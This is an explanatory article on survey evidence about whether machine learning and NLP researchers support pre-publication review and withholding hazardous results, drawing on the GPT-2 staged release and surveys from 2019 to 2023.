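# Do machine learning researchers support withholding hazardous results? The survey evidence

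## What does withholding mean, and what have researchers been asked about it?

Withholding, in scientific research, means choosing not to publish all or part of a work because of the harm it could enable. Biologists and computer-security specialists have long debated the practice. The debate is newer in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and withholding conflicts with how people in the field usually work.

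Machine learning researchers publish fast and in the open. They often post a paper online as a preprint, which anyone can read before peer review, and submit it to a conference, where papers carry the weight that journal articles carry in most other fields. Many also make their code public. They publish openly because other teams need to rerun an experiment to check its result, and because a researcher's standing depends on what she has published. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, wrote that the field embraces open access, as a critic who wanted norms for withholding some results. Open publishing doesn't show whether researchers would support withholding a hazardous result, meaning a finding, method, dataset or model whose publication could help someone cause serious harm. Several teams have asked them about this since 2019.

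### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 turned withholding from an academic topic into a dispute in 2019, the year of the earliest of these surveys. GPT-2, which the AI laboratory announced on 14 February, is a language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word and can then write passages of its own. It learned from 8 million web pages and has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Researchers also call these numbers weights, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

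OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 and came with a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text from it. OpenAI withheld the dataset, the training code, and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway.

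A day after OpenAI announced that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, described the reaction of academics in language research as largely, though not exclusively, negative. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he wrote that they claimed the model was nothing special and OpenAI was after media attention. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported a more practical objection, that outsiders could not completely verify or replicate the results without the full model.

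OpenAI then published the model in steps, a method now known as staged release, in which a developer releases smaller or more restricted versions first and watches for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sizes as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Meanwhile, outside partners, including Cornell University and a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, studied possible abuses. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plan to release the full model. Neither did, and the full model came out on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

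With that last step OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This gives little support to either camp. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not easily observe what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The delay may have helped, or a model of that quality may have posed little danger, and one case is not enough to tell which. OpenAI also did not control the outcome alone. A student in Munich rebuilt GPT-2 and decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, but another group published theirs.

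In September and October 2019, authors from two leading machine learning conferences answered survey questions about publication. By then, the third of the four GPT-2 models was public, but the largest had not yet been released.

### Four kinds of restraint

"Withholding" is too vague a word for a questionnaire because researchers can withhold only part of their work, as OpenAI did when it published its GPT-2 findings but kept back the means of using them. Hagendorff ranks such choices by availability, from the idea alone through a concept paper, pseudocode (a program outlined partly in ordinary language), a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. The further along this scale an author goes, the less skill a malicious reader needs to misuse the work.

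A survey can hardly ask about every step, but it may ask about any of these:

- *Discussing harms before publishing.* The people responsible for a project talk seriously about whether publication could cause harm, and the talk can end in holding something back. This is pre-publication review.
- *Leaving out part of a paper.* The authors publish, but drop a detail such as the exact recipe or the most damaging example.
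- *Not releasing code or weights.* The paper appears and the working tool does not, or it appears later. Staged release belongs here.
- *Not publishing at all.* Nobody outside the team learns of the result.

Discussion is a procedure that may well end with the paper published unchanged, whereas omission, non-release and non-publication are outcomes. These outcomes differ in how easily researchers can reverse them. A team that has kept its model weights private can release them later. Once a developer has made weights available for public download (an open-weight release), however, it cannot withdraw every existing copy, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Private weights can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights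 afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

An invented case shows how differently one person can view the four. Suppose a university team writes a program that reads what a company's employees post online, picks out those most likely to fall for a fraudulent email, and drafts the email. The team built it to help companies test and train their staff, but a fraudster could use it right away. Such work is called dual use because it has a legitimate purpose but can also be used to cause harm.

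Suppose the team asks a colleague, Marta, about the four options. She would certainly have them discuss the harms before publishing, since that takes only an hour or two. She would probably leave out the appendix with the email wordings that fooled the most people, because readers don't need it to follow the argument. She would be less sure about withholding the code. Without it nobody can check the success rate the team reports, but with it a stranger needs no skill to use the trick, so she might share it with security researchers on request. She would not shelve the paper, because fraudsters can find the same trick on their own, and the companies would then not know about it.

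Marta's views are consistent, but a pollster who asked only about discussion would count her as a supporter of restraint, and one who asked only about shelving the paper would count her as an opponent. Conversely, a researcher might think formal reviews waste time and still quietly withhold a truly dangerous result.

Who would be restricted also matters. "Universities should review risky papers" and "the richest AI companies should review risky papers" describe the same procedure, but someone who trusts universities more than companies could easily agree with only the first.

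### Reading the numbers

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which the organisers choose whom to invite. If the list contains only people who published at one conference, the answers are evidence about those people, but little evidence about engineers who build products and never publish. Some organisers have no list and instead post a link on social media and accept anyone who responds, which makes it hard to know whom the answers represent.

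The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. A low rate biases the results only if those who answer differ in their views from those who don't. The resulting error is called nonresponse bias. Suppose a team invites 1,000 researchers, 200 reply, and 60% of the replies favour pre-publication review. If only 40% of the 800 who didn't reply would favour it, the true figure for the whole list is 44%. The team cannot detect this from the replies alone, though it can compare the two groups on public facts such as employer or number of citations.

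Most of the questions here ask respondents to rate a statement on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some scales have a neutral middle, while others leave it out to make people choose a side. Organisers also differ in how they treat people who have no view. If 45 of 100 people agree, 30 disagree and 25 cannot say, agreement can correctly be reported as 45% of everybody or 60% of those who took a side. Some teams also convert the answers into numbers, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and report the average. An average of 1 could mean that everyone somewhat agrees, or that half agree strongly and half are neutral.

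The margin of error describes how far a percentage might stray from the truth merely because of who happened to land in the sample. For a share *p* among *n* answers the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 60% of 500 respondents agree, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so a plausible range is 56% to 64%. With 50 respondents the margin is about 14 points, and the view held by 60% of them could easily be a minority view in the wider population. The formula assumes a random sample from a large population. It does not account for nonresponse bias or loaded questions, and it has little meaning for a group the organisers picked by hand.

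### The surveys

Four surveys are directly relevant to restraint in publishing. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. Two others surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the part of the field that deals with human language: *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) and *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023). *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked specialists what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks.

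*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a larger survey of AI authors, from October 2023, that focused on the timing of AI progress, its future impact and AI safety. The survey took most of its questions from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is useful for tracking changes in attitude but not for measuring views on publication.

None of the three teams that relied on fixed questions asked directly whether a hazardous result should go entirely unpublished. The closest question, in the 2019 questionnaire, is about how openly researchers should share their results and does not mention harm.

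| Survey | Fieldwork | Who was asked | Answers | Kind of restraint in the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors with papers at NeurIPS or ICML | 524 of 3,030 invited | Discussing harms before publishing; also how openly to share methods, results, code, data and trained models, with no mention of harm |
| Kaffee and colleagues | April–June 2022 | NLP researchers and practitioners, through an open online call | 48 complete, from 256 participants | No single kind: what respondents themselves do to limit misuse |
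| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues | 327 in the target group, 480 in all | Not releasing, for systems that are easy to misuse; the statement also covers building them |
| Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | Hand-picked specialists from AI companies, academia and civil society | 51 of 92 invited | Discussing harms before publishing; not releasing weights |

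## Do ML researchers support reviewing work for harm before it is published?

In a survey by Zhang and colleagues in the autumn of 2019, 223 machine learning researchers agreed that institutions in their field should review potentially harmful work before publishing it, 126 disagreed and 24 did not know. It is the only one of the four surveys that asked ordinary conference authors about pre-publication review. The team has since described the result as 59%, as "a majority" and as part of "a strong majority". How much we can conclude from it depends on who answered and exactly what they agreed to.

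### The people who answered

Six researchers ran the survey: Baobao Zhang of Cornell University; Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford; and Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania. Most people on their list had papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. The rest had published at the same conferences in 2015 and had answered a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The team chose these conferences because they were large, general and widely cited, and because the 2016 survey had used them.

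The team emailed 3,030 researchers and collected answers between 16 September and 13 October. One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card. 524 people (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire, which took a median of about 17 minutes. The team publicly registered its analysis plan, which limits how much researchers can search their data for a result they like.

Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) reported on the migration part of the same questionnaire in *Skilled and Mobile*. Respondents worked or studied in 27 countries, including 209 in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom and 21 in China. The team had no country recorded for 72 respondents. A third were doctoral students, and four in five worked at least partly in academia. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their list may lean towards theoretical work and underrepresent company researchers who build products and seldom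 publish.

The published table for the question about review shows answers from 373 of the 524 survey respondents, with no blanks. The next question asked each person to rate how openly researchers should share three parts of a project, and the ratings total 1,119, exactly three times 373. Evidently 373 people reached the publication questions and answered both.

Fatigue may explain some of the loss, since the publication items come last among the governance questions in the appendix. The item just before them was seen by 453 people. A technical error may also have contributed. According to Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the error left some questions out for part of the sample, and the team sent out a corrected version that people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. The paper does not identify the missing questions. If the publication items were among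 them, some of the 373 answers date from March 2020.

The two papers also count respondents differently. The forecasting paper draws all 524 from the 2,652 authors at the 2018 conferences, a response rate of 20%, and counts the people from the 2016 survey separately, with 84 replies from 352. The governance paper gives 524 as the total number of replies from 3,030 people. Both cannot be right, but the difference hardly affects the question about review, where the relevant number is 373, or 12% of those invited.

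The 151 people who did not answer could have changed the result. If all of them had disagreed, support among all 524 would have been 43%. For support to stay above half, 40 of the 151, or a little over a quarter, would have had to agree. That seems likely, since 60% of those who answered agreed, but it is an inference about people whose views were not recorded.

### What respondents read

Before answering, respondents read a definition. Pre-publication review meant that, for work with "some chance of adverse impacts", there is a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publication. The discussion had to meet three conditions:

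- *Informed.* It includes the lead and senior authors.
- *Substantive.* It lasts at least an hour.
- *Serious.* It can lead to real-world decisions, for example "not to publish parts of the research in question".

The team then asked respondents to consider the costs, such as researchers' time, and rate this statement: "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review."

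The definition is carefully worded. Without it, one respondent might have pictured an informal chat and another government censorship. Requiring the discussion to be serious also stops people from agreeing to a mere formality. Several parts of the definition are still ambiguous, and some of these ambiguities would tend to raise agreement while others would lower it.

The threshold is low. Almost any advance in image recognition has some chance of an adverse impact, since somebody could build it into a surveillance camera. Read literally, the definition would require an hour-long meeting for a large part of the field's output. Respondents who read it that way had much more reason to object to the time required than those who imagined reviewing only the occasional alarming project.

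"Ethical implications" cover far more than hazardous results. A team might spend the discussion on whether the people in a dataset consented to their inclusion, or on whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly. A researcher who cares a great deal about fairness but thinks talk of dangerous models is overblown could sincerely agree with the statement, so her agreement would be little evidence of what she would do with a method that helps criminals.

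The definition of review requires the lead and senior authors to take part and does not mention anyone from outside the project. This probably made review easier to accept, because nobody would have to submit their work to a committee, but it could also have put off people who think authors are poor judges of their own work.

NeurIPS adopted a stricter policy soon afterward, for its 2020 meeting. It required authors to submit a statement of their work's impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues call this a form of pre-publication review, but it differed considerably from the one in their survey question because outsiders gave the advice and the conference made the decision. The survey took place before the policy, so its answers don't show how researchers would have responded to it.

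The instruction probably lowered agreement a little by reminding respondents that review takes time. But time is a small part of the burden. If a laboratory published 100 papers a year, with five authors each spending an hour on review, it would spend 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. Outsiders raised a more serious objection to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which was that nobody could fully check the results without the full model. Respondents were free to weigh that drawback too, but the wording did not remind them of it.

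Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. If the questionnaire followed the order of the appendix, respondents had already considered AI safety and two uses of AI by the military or intelligence agencies, which the team picked at random for each person from lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance and logistics. Those who opposed a use had said what they would do if their employer worked on it. Respondents had also judged Google's decision to drop Project Maven, a contract to develop image analysis for the US Department of Defense. Thinking about harmful uses of their field may have made respondents more willing to support review before publication. The survey can't measure this effect, which could be zero.

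### The answers

| Answer | People | Share of all 373 | Share of the 349 with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39.4% | 42.1% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| Don't know | 24 | 6.4% | |

By Zhang and colleagues' counts, 223 of 373 respondents (59.8%) supported reviewing work for harm before publication, and 33.8% opposed it. The team reported 59% support because it added two rounded shares, 20% and 39%. Excluding respondents who did not know, 63.9% supported review and 36.1% opposed it.

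For 60% of 373 answers, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.598 \times 0.402}{373}} \approx 0.05$$

or five percentage points, which gives a range of about 55% to 65%. Chance in who happened to answer is therefore an unlikely explanation for the majority.

Most of the support was mild. Two thirds of those who agreed chose "somewhat", and only one respondent in five agreed strongly. Opponents were fewer but slightly more likely to feel strongly, with 54 of the 126 disagreeing strongly. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the 349 people with a view averaged 0.34, about a third of the way from an even split to "somewhat agree".

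People interested in AI safety were more likely to agree. Zhang and colleagues described AI safety research as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, then asked respondents how familiar they were with it and how much priority it deserved. Among the 257 people in this analysis, familiarity and priority were each associated with greater support for review, even when the team considered them together. The associations were modest, with coefficients of about 0.15 for familiarity and 0.25 for priority on a scale where strong disagreement and strong agreement are 4 points apart. The direction of influence is unclear, since reading about safety might persuade people to support review, or cautious people might be drawn to both.

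### Agreeing to a discussion

Two researchers could both tick "somewhat agree" while expecting different things from a review. One might expect authors to talk for an hour, find nothing wrong and publish 99 papers out of 100 unchanged, and still think the habit is worth the time. The other might believe that researchers publish far too much dangerous detail, and hope the meetings will hold back one paper in ten. They might well disagree about a real decision, such as whether to release the fraudulent-email program from the earlier example.

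So the 60% does not measure the share of respondents who would withhold results in a given case. That share could even be higher, because some of the 126 who disagreed may object only to the procedure. They may distrust company managers, for instance, or think that good researchers already weigh possible harms without a policy.

The answers are more useful as evidence against the idea that the field rejects restraint outright. Respondents had just read that a review could lead to parts of the research going unpublished, so anyone who believes that researchers must always publish everything had a good reason to disagree. Only a third of respondents disagreed, and 14% of all respondents disagreed strongly. A third is probably an overestimate of how many oppose restraint on principle, since there were other reasons to disagree. The true share could still be higher, because non-publication was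 only an example of what a review might decide. A respondent who opposes all withholding could have agreed while thinking of milder outcomes, such as adding a warning or alerting a company before the paper comes out.

Another result suggests that support for review is separate from support for secrecy. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same two safety measures predicted how openly people thought researchers should share their work, and found no significant link. The respondents who cared most about safety wanted more review but did not detectably want less sharing, though an analysis of 256 people could have missed a weak link.

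The individual answers would show, for instance, whether the respondents who rejected review were also the ones who wanted code and models shared every time. The team did not release these answers in full because it had promised respondents privacy and people in so small a community would be easy to identify. Outsiders have only the totals and the breakdowns in the appendix.

### No middle option

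The question used a four-point scale with no neutral option, so respondents had to lean one way or the other or choose "I don't know", as 24 did. "I don't know" suits people who are unsure what they think, but those who had considered the arguments and found them balanced had no option that matched their view.

Another question in the survey, about Google's decision on Project Maven, did let respondents answer that they neither supported nor opposed it, and 102 of the 453 who saw the question (about 23%) chose that answer. For a rough idea of how much a neutral option could matter, suppose the same proportion had chosen one on pre-publication review, and that they had all come from the two "somewhat" groups in proportion to their size. Then 56 supporters and 28 opponents would have moved to the neutral option, leaving support at 45% and opposition at 26%.

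This is an illustration, not an estimate. Maven was a specific event that some respondents may never have followed, and a question about a general principle might draw fewer neutral answers, or more. But the illustration does show that whether supporters are a majority depends partly on the form of the question. Their lead over opponents depends on it less. In the illustration the lead shrinks from 26 points to 19, and removing it would take a much odder pattern of neutral answers, with at least 97 supporters and no opponents moving to the middle.

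Leaving out the midpoint is a legitimate choice, since a neutral option can attract people who only want to finish quickly. But without one, a slight lean looks the same as a considered opinion, and 219 of the 373 respondents chose one of the two "somewhat" answers.

### Institutions, and one's own papers

The statement covered what institutions should do, but it grouped firms, governments and universities together, so respondents had to give one answer for all of them. This is awkward because respondents did not view these institutions alike. When they rated their trust in organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3, they gave scientific associations more than 2. They gave national governments relatively low scores, and their trust in technology companies varied considerably between firms.

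The question also asked about institutions' policies, not the respondent's own work. It is easier to agree that institutions should have a policy than to accept cutting the best section of one's own paper. A researcher might also be strict about her own work but dislike rules for others. The survey did not ask respondents what they would do with their own papers, so it is unknown how many of the 223 supporters had ever discussed a paper's possible harms before publishing it, or would delay one to do so. It did ask people who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of those 225 people, 75% said that they would avoid working on the project and 42% that they would resign or threaten to. These are only stated intentions, but they give some idea of how strong the opposition is.

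### How the team summarised the result

Readers who saw only an abstract may have come away with too strong an impression of the support for review. The preprint abstract, which is still on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "a strong majority" to describe support for both prioritising AI safety research and having institutions conduct pre-publication review. Zhang and colleagues revised other parts of the abstract for the journal, changing the opening sentence and replacing "the top AI/ML conferences" with "two top AI/ML conferences", but they left the sentence on review unchanged.

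The body of the journal article, published in August 2021, uses plainer wording than the abstract. Zhang and colleagues write there that "a majority of respondents agree", and their list of key results puts the 59% at the end of a point about researchers' "nuanced views" on sharing. The abstract applies "strong majority" to both this finding and the finding that 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority, though the phrase fits the second better. A hurried reader could also take it to mean that most people agreed strongly, when a fifth did.

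The article's conclusion makes a different slip. It reports that the majority think "researchers should conduct pre-publication reviews", but respondents had rated a statement about institutions. The team also took the answers as a sign that researchers want to address the misuse of their work. This is a reasonable guess, but the definition covered ethical implications of every kind, so a respondent could have agreed without thinking of misuse.

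Zhang and colleagues corrected the emphasis in a short version for the 2022 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They kept "a strong majority" for AI safety but wrote only "a majority" for pre-publication review. The data had not changed, and the later wording is the better one to quote.

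## Which parts of a project do researchers think must be shared?

The 373 people who answered the review question in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of a project. They thought researchers should share almost everything openly, while 60% of them supported a review that could end in withholding. These views don't necessarily conflict, because the survey did not describe any of the parts as dangerous. The ratings show what respondents thought researchers should normally do, not what they would want done with a hazardous result.

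### Seven parts and six levels

The team divided a project into seven parts that respondents might see: a high-level description of the method, a detailed description of the method, the results, the algorithm, the runnable code that implements it, the training data, and the trained model with its weights.

Each respondent saw three of the seven parts, picked at random, and gave a view on "publicly sharing" them, for instance at a conference, in a journal or online. This kept the task short but cost some precision, since only 143 to 174 people rated each part. They chose from six answers:

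- 5: "It must be shared every time"
- 4: "Researchers need a very strong reason not to share"
- 3: "Researchers are encouraged to share"
- 2: "It's preferred that researchers share but it's not paramount that they do"
- 1: "It's completely up to the researchers to share or not to share"
- 0: "It doesn't matter"

The scale had no option for respondents who think researchers should usually keep a part of a project private. The lowest they could answer was 0 or 1, the same as respondents who didn't mind either way. This probably inflated the averages only a little, because even for trained models just about 9% chose 0 or 1.

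| Part of the project | Average | "Every time" (5) | "Very strong reason" (4) | "Encouraged" (3) | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 172 |
| Results | 4.63 | 74% | 19% | 5% | 174 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 66% | 21% | 9% | 161 |
| Algorithm | 4.30 | not published | not published | not published | 153 |
| Code | 3.74 | 27% | 31% | 34% | 143 |
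| Training data | 3.54 | 16% | 40% | 29% | 173 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 22% | 31% | 27% | 143 |

The team's chart of the individual answers leaves out the algorithm, so only its average is available.

Respondents insisted most on sharing the parts that a reader needs to understand the work, which all averaged 4.3 or more, and less on the parts needed to rerun or use it, which averaged below 3.75. Code, training data and trained models had similar averages. The margin of error on the average for trained models is about 0.2, so it can't be told apart from the average for training data and can only just be told apart from the average for code.

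Respondents disagreed most about trained models. More of them chose the top level for models than for training data, but more also chose one of the bottom three levels (20% compared with 14%).

### What the 22% means

Of the researchers surveyed, 22% said that the trained model must be released every time. Another 31% said that researchers need a very strong reason to withhold it, which is not opposition to release. The 22% is easy to misread without the second figure. *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics*, a news item from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that "Only 22 percent believed that published research should include a trained model."

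Together these two groups make up 53%, or 80% with those who chose "encouraged". Which figure best describes support for releasing models depends on how strong the support has to be, but the 22% counts only people who would allow no exceptions. With 143 ratings, the margin of error on the 53% is about 8 points, so it is unclear whether a majority of the wider group would demand at least a very strong reason for withholding a model. It is much clearer that most would at least encourage release.

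Zhang and colleagues were more accurate when they wrote that respondents wanted the sharing of code, training data and trained models "encouraged but not required". This fits the averages, which lie between 3 and 4, but for each part, more than half of those who rated it chose 4 or 5, which is a stronger demand than encouragement.

Respondents who put more weight on AI safety gave sharing much the same scores as the rest. This is evidence against attributing the lower scores for code and models to caution about misuse, although both are towards the riskier end of Hagendorff's ranking.

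There are more ordinary explanations. Dalgali and Crowston, of Syracuse University, surveyed academics and users of GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, about sharing trained models, which they describe as a hybrid of data and software. People who had shared a model hoped for citations, a good reputation and feedback, among other things. Someone who sees sharing as a way to earn credit may well think that researchers should be free not to share.

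### A default and its exceptions

Respondents who chose 4 for code thought that researchers who withhold it should have to justify doing so. They can still support withholding a hazardous result, because the prospect of serious harm is about as strong a reason as anyone could give. Nearly four in five of those who rated trained models chose 4 or lower, so their answers do not rule out withholding a dangerous model.

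That doesn't mean they would support it. The team never said what counts as a very strong reason, and a respondent could have been thinking only of medical records in the training data.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce published AI studies. The attempt succeeded for 86% of the studies that came with both code and data, and for 33% of those that came with data alone. These percentages are based on small counts, 6 of 7 and 5 of 15, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026).

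The replication team thought that requiring code and data from every study could be too strict. It concluded that sharing both should be "the default expectation" and that researchers who don't share should have to argue why they can't. This is close to an answer of 4, but the team based it on reproducibility, without considering hazards.

Sharing is also common in practice, though with many exceptions. Coakley and colleagues used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, and found that the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

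Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, studied five conferences, three of which the other study also covered. They found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell markedly in 2025, while the share with model weights fell less. In their experience, authors leave out code because they had no time to tidy it, because the developer has left, or because a company objects on legal, security or competitive grounds. These totals don't show whether authors withheld code because they feared misuse or for other reasons, such as lack of time.

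Some writers on misuse had proposed openness with exceptions before the survey. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) stressed that there are good reasons for openness, but raised the idea of assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern, such as digital security.

One principle of the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI is that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". Another is that it is prudent to restrict access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, saw a conflict between the two. A researcher can hold both by treating the second as an exception to the first, but she must then judge how probable misuse is, often before anyone outside her team has seen the work.

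Even respondents who answered 5 may accept some exceptions. They rated "code" with no mention of hazardous kinds, such as code for breaking into computers, and probably pictured the kind of paper they usually write. People often say "always" about a good rule without thinking of the rare cases in which they would break it.

Other respondents do mean it. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), which discusses how to release research that others could use to make convincing fakes, says machine learning researchers favour openness because it spreads the benefits of research and lets them criticise and build on one another's work. It adds that people who see openness as a fundamental value may object on principle to cautious release. The survey gives no way to tell these two kinds of respondent apart.

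### Supporting review and sharing together

Outsiders cannot count the people who both supported review and chose 5 for a given part, but they can calculate a minimum. The team picked at random which parts each person rated, so about 60% of the people who rated the results should have supported review, as in the whole sample. Of this group, 74% chose 5. The two shares add up to 134%, so at least about 34% of the group must have done both.

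The same calculation gives at least 26% for the detailed description of methods. For trained models the shares add up to only 82%, so perhaps no supporter of review wanted models released every time. Any respondents who contradicted themselves are more likely to have done so over descriptions and results than over models.

A respondent can answer 5 and still support pre-publication review without contradiction. Jonas, an invented respondent, develops speech software at a university and somewhat agrees that institutions should practise such review. Asked about results, code and trained models, he answers 5, 4 and 3, with ordinary papers in mind. He thinks results must always be shared, because authors who report only their good results mislead everyone. Code lets others check the work, so he thinks anyone who withholds it owes them a very good explanation. He finds shared models useful, but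 thinks a small team can't always find the time to maintain one for strangers.

A year later his group builds a program that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The authors meet for an hour, as the policy he supported requires. They decide to publish the method and the results, including how often it fooled listeners. They withhold the trained model and give the code only to teams that build detectors for fake speech.

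Jonas can agree to all of this without changing his three answers. The results are public, the risk of telephone fraud is a very strong reason to restrict the code, and he thought only that researchers should be encouraged to share models.

Jonas's answers would conflict if the results themselves were dangerous. Suppose the group also tried the program on the voice checks of five banks and got past two of them. A table naming those two banks is a result, and Jonas said that researchers must always share results. He could follow that rule and publish the names, or he could decide that he had never meant to include a list of targets and withhold the table until the banks fix the fault. At least a third of the people who rated results gave the same pair of answers as Jonas, but the team did not ask them about a case like this.

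## What do language-technology researchers say about work that is easily misused, and what do they do?

The 2019 survey asked how openly researchers should share code and models, but did not describe any as dangerous. In the spring of 2022, two teams asked people in natural language processing directly about misuse. Michael and colleagues asked whether it is wrong to release a system that is easy to misuse, and most who took a side said it is. Kaffee and colleagues asked researchers what they do to limit misuse of their own work, and the most common answer was that they do nothing.

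### Is it wrong to release a system that is easy to misuse?

Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June. They targeted people who had written at least two papers in the previous three years for the conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main learned society. By their count 6,323 people qualified, and 327 of them (about 5%) completed the questionnaire. The team advertised on Twitter, in chat groups, through the ACL's mailing list and at a conference in Dublin, and emailed some prolific authors personally, so the sample was not random. The team also gave $10 to charity for each respondent.

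The respondents were not representative of the field. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8% of respondents and 26% of members. More than a third of the respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter.

Respondents rated the claim that it is "unethical to build and publicly release a system" if the system "can easily be used in harmful ways". They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and were instructed to pick a weak answer even if they leaned only slightly. They could also answer that the question was ill-posed, that they did not know enough, or that they preferred not to say.

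Of those who took a side, 59% agreed. The team left other kinds of answer out of its percentages, and these made up less than 20% of the answers to every question in the survey. If they made up close to 20% here, about 47% of all 327 respondents agreed, so the claim may not have had majority support.

The claim is about building and releasing a system together, so researchers can agree with it whether they object to building the system at all or only to releasing it. Neither view requires believing that the findings should go unpublished. Marta, the invented colleague who would publish the study of fraudulent emails but share its code only on request, could readily agree. The 59% is therefore evidence about support for withholding working systems, but very weak evidence about support for withholding results.

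Michael and colleagues conceded that the item's wording was vague, since a sensible answer depends on how easily the system can be misused and how its authors release it. They wanted a rough idea of whether researchers feel responsible for what others do with their work. Their charts label the item "It is unethical to build easily-misusable systems", which leaves out release. Kaffee and colleagues turn this label into a question and quote it as though people had answered it, but respondents saw only the full claim.

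This 59% is not comparable to the 59% who supported pre-publication review in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, because the two teams asked different groups different questions and calculated their percentages differently. The matching figures don't confirm each other or show that opinion stayed the same for three years.

Women agreed much more often than men, by 74% to 53%. The team also found a weak cluster of opinions in which people who considered artificial general intelligence an important concern tended to call these releases unethical. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar link in 2019 between concern for AI safety and support for review.

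Only 41% thought that governments should regulate the development and deployment of language systems. Some of the people who said it was wrong to release an easily misused system evidently did not want government regulation. They may prefer to leave such decisions to researchers, but respondents also complained that the question combined development with deployment and did not specify the kind of regulation.

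### What researchers expect their colleagues to think

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of the 6,323 would agree with each claim. Respondents chose a range, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the team averaged the midpoints. For the claim about easily misused systems, the average guess was 57%, close to the 59% who agreed.

Guesses like these can show where researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. If most researchers privately disliked the release of dangerous systems but believed that nearly all the others approved, those with doubts might keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric, and their silence would help to persuade others that everybody approved. The survey found misjudgements this large on other questions. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in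 language processing, but only 17% did. They guessed that 53% wanted more use of insights from neighbouring fields, and 82% did.

Respondents correctly expected the field to be divided, leaning slightly towards calling the release of easily misused systems unethical, so there is no sign of a silent majority on either side. A researcher who argues in her laboratory for keeping a system private should therefore expect both support and opposition, and probably already does.

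However, an accurate average is weaker evidence than it looks. People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, and if everyone had chosen the middle band, the average would have been 50%, only 9 points off. The team raised this possibility for its results as a whole. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. On government regulation, the average guess was close to the truth, although 31% of respondents thought fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would be in favour.

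Michael and colleagues suggested reading the answers as something between belief and signalling, because people may agree with a claim mainly to show which camp they belong to. This is a particular worry with claims about ethics, since it is easy to call a harmful act wrong. Kaffee and colleagues asked about something closer to what researchers do.

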